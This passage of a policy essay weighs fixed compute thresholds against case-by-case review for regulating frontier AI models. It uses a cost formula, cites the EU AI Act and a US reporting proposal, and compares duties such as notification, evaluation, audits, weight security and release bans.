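Officials could instead adjust each model's compute for improvements in training methods. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is the amount an older method would have needed to produce equally good results. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations performs as well as an older one trained with 2 × 10^25, its effective compute is 2 × 10^25. A threshold based on this measure would not have to fall as methods improved. But a developer can only forecast effective compute until it has tested the model, and such forecasts are unreliable. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

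## When a number should be conclusive

A conclusive threshold removes the need to judge each model individually, but it also imposes duties on the developers of some harmless ones. Heim and Koessler would therefore attach to it mostly duties that cost little to meet. The acceptable cost of a duty depends on how much a review would cost and how often the review would be wrong.

### Comparing costs above the threshold

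Once lawmakers have chosen a threshold and a duty, they still have to decide whether the duty applies to every model above the threshold, or whether officials review each model first and excuse the harmless ones. A rough comparison of the two options requires seven quantities. The example values are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of models above the threshold that are dangerous | 0.3 |
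| B | Cost of the duty for a harmless model | To be found |
| R | Cost of reviewing one model | 1 |
| U | Cost of the uncertainty while the developer waits | 2 |
| a | Chance that the review wrongly keeps a harmless model under the duty | 0.1 |
| b | Chance that the review wrongly lets a dangerous model out | 0.1 |
| H | Harm that results from letting it out, less what its developer saves | 20 |

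(In Posner's formula, R stood for something else, the one-time cost of making a rule.)

Under a conclusive rule, dangerous models bear the duty, as the law intends. The only waste is the burden on harmless models, which averages

(1 − p) × B

for each model above the threshold. Under review, every model costs R + U. Some harmless models still bear the duty by mistake, and some dangerous ones escape it, so the average cost is

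R + U + (1 − p) × a × B + p × b × H.

The rule is cheaper if the first amount is smaller than the second. Taking (1 − p) × a × B from both sides leaves

(1 − p) × (1 − a) × B < R + U + p × b × H.

The left side is what review saves by excusing harmless models, and the right side is what review costs, including the harm from its mistakes. With the example values, the left side is 0.63 × B and the right side is 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, so the rule is better if B, the cost of the duty, is less than about $5.7 million. If H is $10,000 million instead, which could represent a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, the right side rises to 303 and the rule is better up to about $481 million.

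Those break-even figures move a good deal when the other values change:

| Case | Break-even B if H = 20 | Break-even B if H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Example values | 5.7 | 481 |
| Fewer dangerous models (p = 0.05) | 3.6 | 62 |
| Review that misses less (b = 0.01) | 4.9 | 52 |
| Review that is hard to pass (a = 0.5, b = 0.02) | 8.9 | 180 |

As a fixed threshold ages, it covers more models that are far behind the best. The second row shows that review then becomes worthwhile for less burdensome duties. The last row resembles the EU AI Act, which makes the provider prove that its model is harmless. Putting the burden of proof on the provider keeps more harmless models subject to the duties but exempts fewer dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only when the possible harm is large.

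Review can't save more than B, the cost of the duty, because (1 − p) × (1 − a) can't exceed 1. So if reviewing a model costs at least as much as the duty, the rule does at least as well as review, whatever the estimate of danger.

Lawmakers can also drop the duty. With H at 20, dropping it costs p × H, or $6 million a model. Review is the cheapest of the three options only if the duty costs between $5.7 million and about $34 million. Below that range the rule is cheaper, and above it having no duty is cheaper.

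### Dangerous models below the threshold

The formula's largest omission is dangerous models that never reach the threshold, a mistake that the hacking tests of open-weight models suggest is common.

Designation, as in the EU act, can correct it. Suppose officials suspect a particular model below the threshold, and q is the chance that it is dangerous. If the duty prevents the harm, reviewing the model is worthwhile when

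q × (1 − b) × H > R + U + (1 − q) × a × B.

If B is 5 and the other values stay the same, q has to be above about 19 per cent when H is 20, but only above about 0.04 per cent, or one chance in 2,600, when H is 10,000. Officials who fear very large harms therefore have reason to look at many small models.

Officials' power to designate models imposes costs even on developers they never review. If 200 developers below the threshold each spend $50,000 on legal advice because officials might designate their models, they spend $10 million in total. Publishing the grounds for designation, such as scores on named hacking tests, would reduce that cost.

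A legislature could make 10^26 operations a conclusive threshold, which developers of models above it could not rebut, and still let officials designate models below it. None of the laws with compute thresholds does quite this for individual models, but it would suit a duty that costs little to comply with and addresses a serious danger.

The formula also assumes that officials review every model above the threshold. In the EU, they consider an exemption only if the provider asks for one. If only the developers of harmless models asked, review would cost less and no dangerous models would be exempted, and the break-even cost would fall from $5.7 million to $3.3 million. But developers of dangerous models have the same reason to ask, and some will believe that their models are harmless.

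Uncertainty also arises outside review, since developers near a threshold may be unsure which operations count. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, an economic analysis of accident law, argues that a rule with uncertain boundaries still gives people different incentives from an open balancing test. That seems right for compute. A dispute over whether to count operations used to generate synthetic data matters to a developer planning 9.9 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, but not to one planning 10^25 or 10^27. A vague test of risk could leave all three unsure whether they are covered.

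Nobody can measure p, b or H for real models with any confidence, so a break-even figure of $5.7 million is not very reliable. The formula is more useful for a duty that costs far less or far more than any plausible break-even figure.

### Notification

Notification is the easiest duty to base on a number alone. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed permanent reporting rules under Executive Order 14110. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would have required a company to email BIS every quarter if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. BIS would then have sent more detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

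BIS estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. If the work were shared equally, each company would spend about 333 hours a year if there were 15 of them, or 1,000 hours if there were five. At an assumed $200 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $200,000. Open-ended questions could take longer to answer than the agency expected, but that cost would have to rise fivefold to reach the $1 million assumed for reviewing a single model.

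A review to decide who must notify would also defeat the purpose of notification, because officials can't review a model they haven't heard of. The main hidden cost of notifying is the risk of a leak. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. A company could lose much more than $200,000 if a competitor learned its training plans.

### Evaluation and outside audits

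Evaluation costs more, but probably still less than the break-even figure. The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, whose *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) costed a demanding European Parliament draft of the EU act. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and outside experts at $3,000 a day. It also allowed for models that fail their first outside evaluation, with the chance of failure rising from 10 per cent at 10^24 operations to 90 per cent at 10^26.

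| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | about €483,000 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €137,948 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.82 million | about €0.98 million | about €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The percentages look reassuring partly because the investment figures are so large. The Future Society put the total for a 10^26 model at nearly €2 billion, which included the full price of chips that a developer can use again for its next model. The organisation was also arguing for stricter duties, and it counted only the work that the draft would have added to what companies already did. It said its figures had significant limitations. The euro totals are more useful than the percentages, but they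 also predate today's long tests of models that use tools.

At €1.4 million, evaluation costs well below the $5.7 million break-even figure, though it would exceed that figure if the true cost were five times as high. The exact cost matters less, however, because officials can't decide whether a model is harmless enough to skip evaluation without evaluating it or relying on someone who has. R is then about as large as B, so the rule can't do worse than the alternative. This holds for a model's first evaluation, the results of which can justify excusing the developer from repeating the same tests after every small update.

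An outside audit may check the company rather than the model, as in Illinois. If such an audit took 200 expert-days at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, it would cost $600,000 a year, or 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million. Reviewing the company's models to see whether it could skip one audit would probably cost more than the audit.

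But audits recur, and after ten years the same company would have paid $6 million. A legislature could reasonably make the number conclusive for the first few audits, then let a company with a clean record and no recent frontier model apply for release or less frequent audits. The EU's high-risk AI systems are a separate class that covers uses such as hiring, but the German statistical office expected a similar pattern for them, with most of the cost at the start. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to the newsletter article *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

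### Securing the model's weights

Protection against theft must be in place before a review ends, so Heim and Koessler accept requiring it immediately, provided the developer may drop it later.

Being able to drop the duty after review is worth less if the developer has already spent much of the money. Suppose the developer of a harmless model spends 40 per cent of the security budget before the review ends. Review can then save only the other 60 per cent, so with the example values, the security cost at which review breaks even rises from $5.7 million to $9.5 million. If security costs less than that, officials might as well leave the duty in place for the life of the model.

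Waiting has its own cost. If thieves have a 1 per cent chance of stealing a dangerous model during the review, and H is $10,000 million, the expected loss is

0.3 × 0.01 × 10,000 = $30 million

for each model above the threshold. Early protection for harmless models that the review will later excuse costs 0.63 × 0.4 × B, which is less than $30 million as long as the whole duty costs less than about $119 million. If H is only $20 million, the expected loss from waiting is $60,000 and early protection is hard to justify unless it is very cheap.

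The cost of security depends on whom the developer has to keep out. Access controls and background checks are cheap compared with the isolated buildings and custom hardware that might stop a foreign intelligence service. The law could therefore require the cheaper measures for every model above a compute threshold, and use tests of the model to decide whether to require the expensive ones.

### Barring a release

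A ban on releasing any model above a threshold is the hardest duty to justify by a number alone. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

That isn't quite the same as B. A developer that knew about the ban would train a smaller model and keep the difference, so B is the value the developer and its customers lose by using the smaller model instead. For a leading model, that loss could still be more than $1 billion.

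At B = 1,000, with the example error rates, a conclusive ban is better than review only if releasing a dangerous model causes more than about $21 billion of harm on average. Some people think it would. A 1 per cent chance of a $2.1 trillion disaster is enough to reach that average, and on that assumption the formula seems to support the ban.

But when so much is at stake, improving the review is better than either option. Reducing b from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would save about $560 million for each model above the threshold. Officials could spend a hundred times the assumed $1 million on each review, and the savings would still far exceed the added cost. The argument for a ban based on compute therefore depends on believing that no available test can find the danger. That belief is a coherent reason not to rely on tests, but it doesn't show that 10^26 is the right limit.

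Proposals for strong control usually require developers who cross the threshold to apply for approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a scheme in which frontier developers would need approval before developing a model and again before deploying it. A compute threshold could determine who has to apply, and officials would decide each application on what they knew about the model. The EU act also leaves its most drastic measure, recalling a model, to case-by-case judgment. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists recalls among the enforcement actions the Commission can take from August 2026, and crossing 10^25 operations doesn't by itself lead to one.

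The five duties fall roughly in this order:

| Duty | What crossing the threshold should do |
|---|---|
| Notification | Settle it |
| Evaluation | Settle the first round and let the results govern the rest |
| Outside audit | Settle it for the first few years |
| Security of weights | Impose it at once, with a way out after testing |
| Bar on release | Start an inquiry |

### Few runs and expensive reviews

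Kaplow's argument that rules suit frequent conduct seems to count against using a rule here, because frontier training runs are rare. The European Commission stated in its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that "a handful of companies" developed the models with systemic risk. Epoch forecast only about ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that requiring one is more reasonable while few developers are covered, because they can afford it and the regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly. Kaplow's test suggests the same conclusion. The paper also points out that developers have better access to the relevant information than officials do, which is a reason to make them write the safety case.

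But the number of cases matters only in relation to what each one costs. On the assumptions used here, judging a frontier model costs $3 million, including the cost of the developer's uncertainty, which is far more than a court spends on an ordinary accident. A detailed rule that took $30 million to research would therefore pay for itself after ten models. That would take one year if ten models a year crossed the threshold, but more than three years if only three did, and by then better training methods may have made the rule obsolete.

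The test also weighs much more heavily against detailed rules than against crude ones. A table of capability scores takes years of research to write, whereas the figure 10^26 took almost none because the states copied it from an executive order. A crude rule takes so little work that a legislature can reasonably write it for ten models, or even for one. The harm comes later, when the rule misclassifies models, and the cost formula already counts that harm for models above the threshold.

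High stakes also make early certainty more valuable. If a review delays a model worth $1 billion by a month, and its developer pays 12 per cent a year for capital, the delay costs about $10 million. Using that figure instead of the $2 million assumed for uncertainty raises the break-even cost of a duty from $5.7 million to about $18 million. A rule that gives one company certainty before it commits a billion dollars can be worth more than a rule that saves thousands of motorists a few dollars each.

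But expensive training runs also justify expensive reviews. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model can pay $3 million for a proper review, and that review is worth more when it frees the developer from a heavier duty. High stakes therefore favour a rule most clearly when the main concern is delay and sunk cost, and review when it is the burden of the duty.

A standard that worked well might turn into a rule anyway. Johnston describes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that courts learn from a run of similar accidents and then turn what they have learned into fixed rules. Johnston's own theory predicts that the law will keep swinging between rules and balancing tests. An AI standard would need enough comparable decisions in a short time to become a rule in the way Holmes described. Ten published decisions a year on models of the same generation might be enough, but three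 decisions on three quite different models would give a fourth developer little to go on.

### Harmless chemicals and harmless models

A finer test also has to change what people do. In Kaplow's example, a simple rule makes firms treat all chemicals as hazardous, while a finer rule exempts the harmless ones. The finer rule saves money if a firm learns that its chemical is harmless before deciding how to dispose of it. A firm that doesn't know will treat the chemical as hazardous anyway, so the finer rule gives it only a legal argument to use later.

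Suppose ten developers face a precaution that costs $5 million each, and seven of their models will turn out to be harmless. A perfect test would save $35 million if all seven developers knew beforehand that their models would be harmless and skipped the precaution. If only two know, the other five take the precaution to be safe, and the test saves $10 million. Reviewing all ten models at $1 million each would cost as much as the test saves.

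How much developers know depends on the model and the timing. A company that trains a very large model only on weather records knows from the start that the model won't help anyone make a virus. Exempting such models by the kind of data they use would change the company's plans and create almost no work for officials. A company that trains a general-purpose model on most of the public internet can't be nearly as sure, and it will take much the same precautions during training under either test.

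After training, the developer can test the model before deciding on safeguards for release. A legal test more precise than a compute threshold changes behaviour at this stage, because a developer with good results can skip a safeguard it would otherwise have built. This is another reason, apart from the cost of each duty, to base the early duties on the compute threshold and the later ones on evidence.

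Finer tests can also change how developers train their models. If a developer could escape a duty by leaving detailed virology papers out of its training data, some would do so, and fewer dangerous models would exist. The cost formula omits this benefit because it treats p as fixed. Under a bare compute threshold, a developer can escape the duty only by training with less compute, which may or may not make the model less dangerous.

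### Vague duties in court

A court can strike down a standard for being too vague, as happened in the Montana speeding case, and the standard then protects nobody. American courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), which concerned a town's licensing rules for shops selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court explained that businesses can be expected to study the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerated more vagueness where the penalties were civil.

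Frontier developers fit that description well. A civil duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm would probably survive a challenge that it was too vague on its face, and negligence law has long imposed similar duties. A criminal penalty for releasing an "unreasonably dangerous" model would be more vulnerable to that challenge. The state acts reduce the problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, since a developer can hardly claim it had no notice of commitments it wrote itself.

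A vague duty can survive a challenge and still work badly. Johnston notes that, according to economic studies, vague balancing tests can make people too careless as well as too careful. Even a law with a clear number can leave a related question vague. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, expects litigation over which models are general enough. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech doesn't qualify, but other specialised systems could be harder to classify.

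### How much officials may decide

Separate limits apply to who fills in the content of a vague law. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has rarely found one missing. *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) upheld a law that told the Environmental Protection Agency to limit air pollution to the level "requisite to protect the public health". The Court didn't require Congress to say how much pollution was too much. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a majority kept this lenient test, with three justices dissenting.

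On that approach, Congress could probably let an agency move a compute threshold or designate smaller models if the statute named the relevant risks and the factors to weigh. Challengers would have a better chance of showing that an agency had exceeded its statute, particularly since courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. State constitutions have their own rules on delegation, which some state courts apply more strictly.

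A number can make broad discretion easier to accept by limiting who is subject to it. The BIS proposal listed topics for the agency's questions but added that the questions "may not be limited to" them. LawAI, a legal research institute, observed that this would have given BIS extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information. The power came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information he considers necessary or appropriate. But the proposal would have let BIS send these questions only to companies with training runs or computing clusters above the stated thresholds, so everyone else would have known they were exempt from them.

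An EU law can let the Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts, and must define the purpose and scope of that power. The Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold fits easily within this limit while the number raises only a presumption, because the capability standard still legally defines the class. If the EU made the number conclusive, changing it would by itself decide which companies bear the heavier duties. A company could then argue more plausibly that the number was an essential element, which only the EU's legislature may change. A conclusive threshold could therefore be harder to update than a presumptive one, even though keeping it current would matter more because of its greater legal effect.
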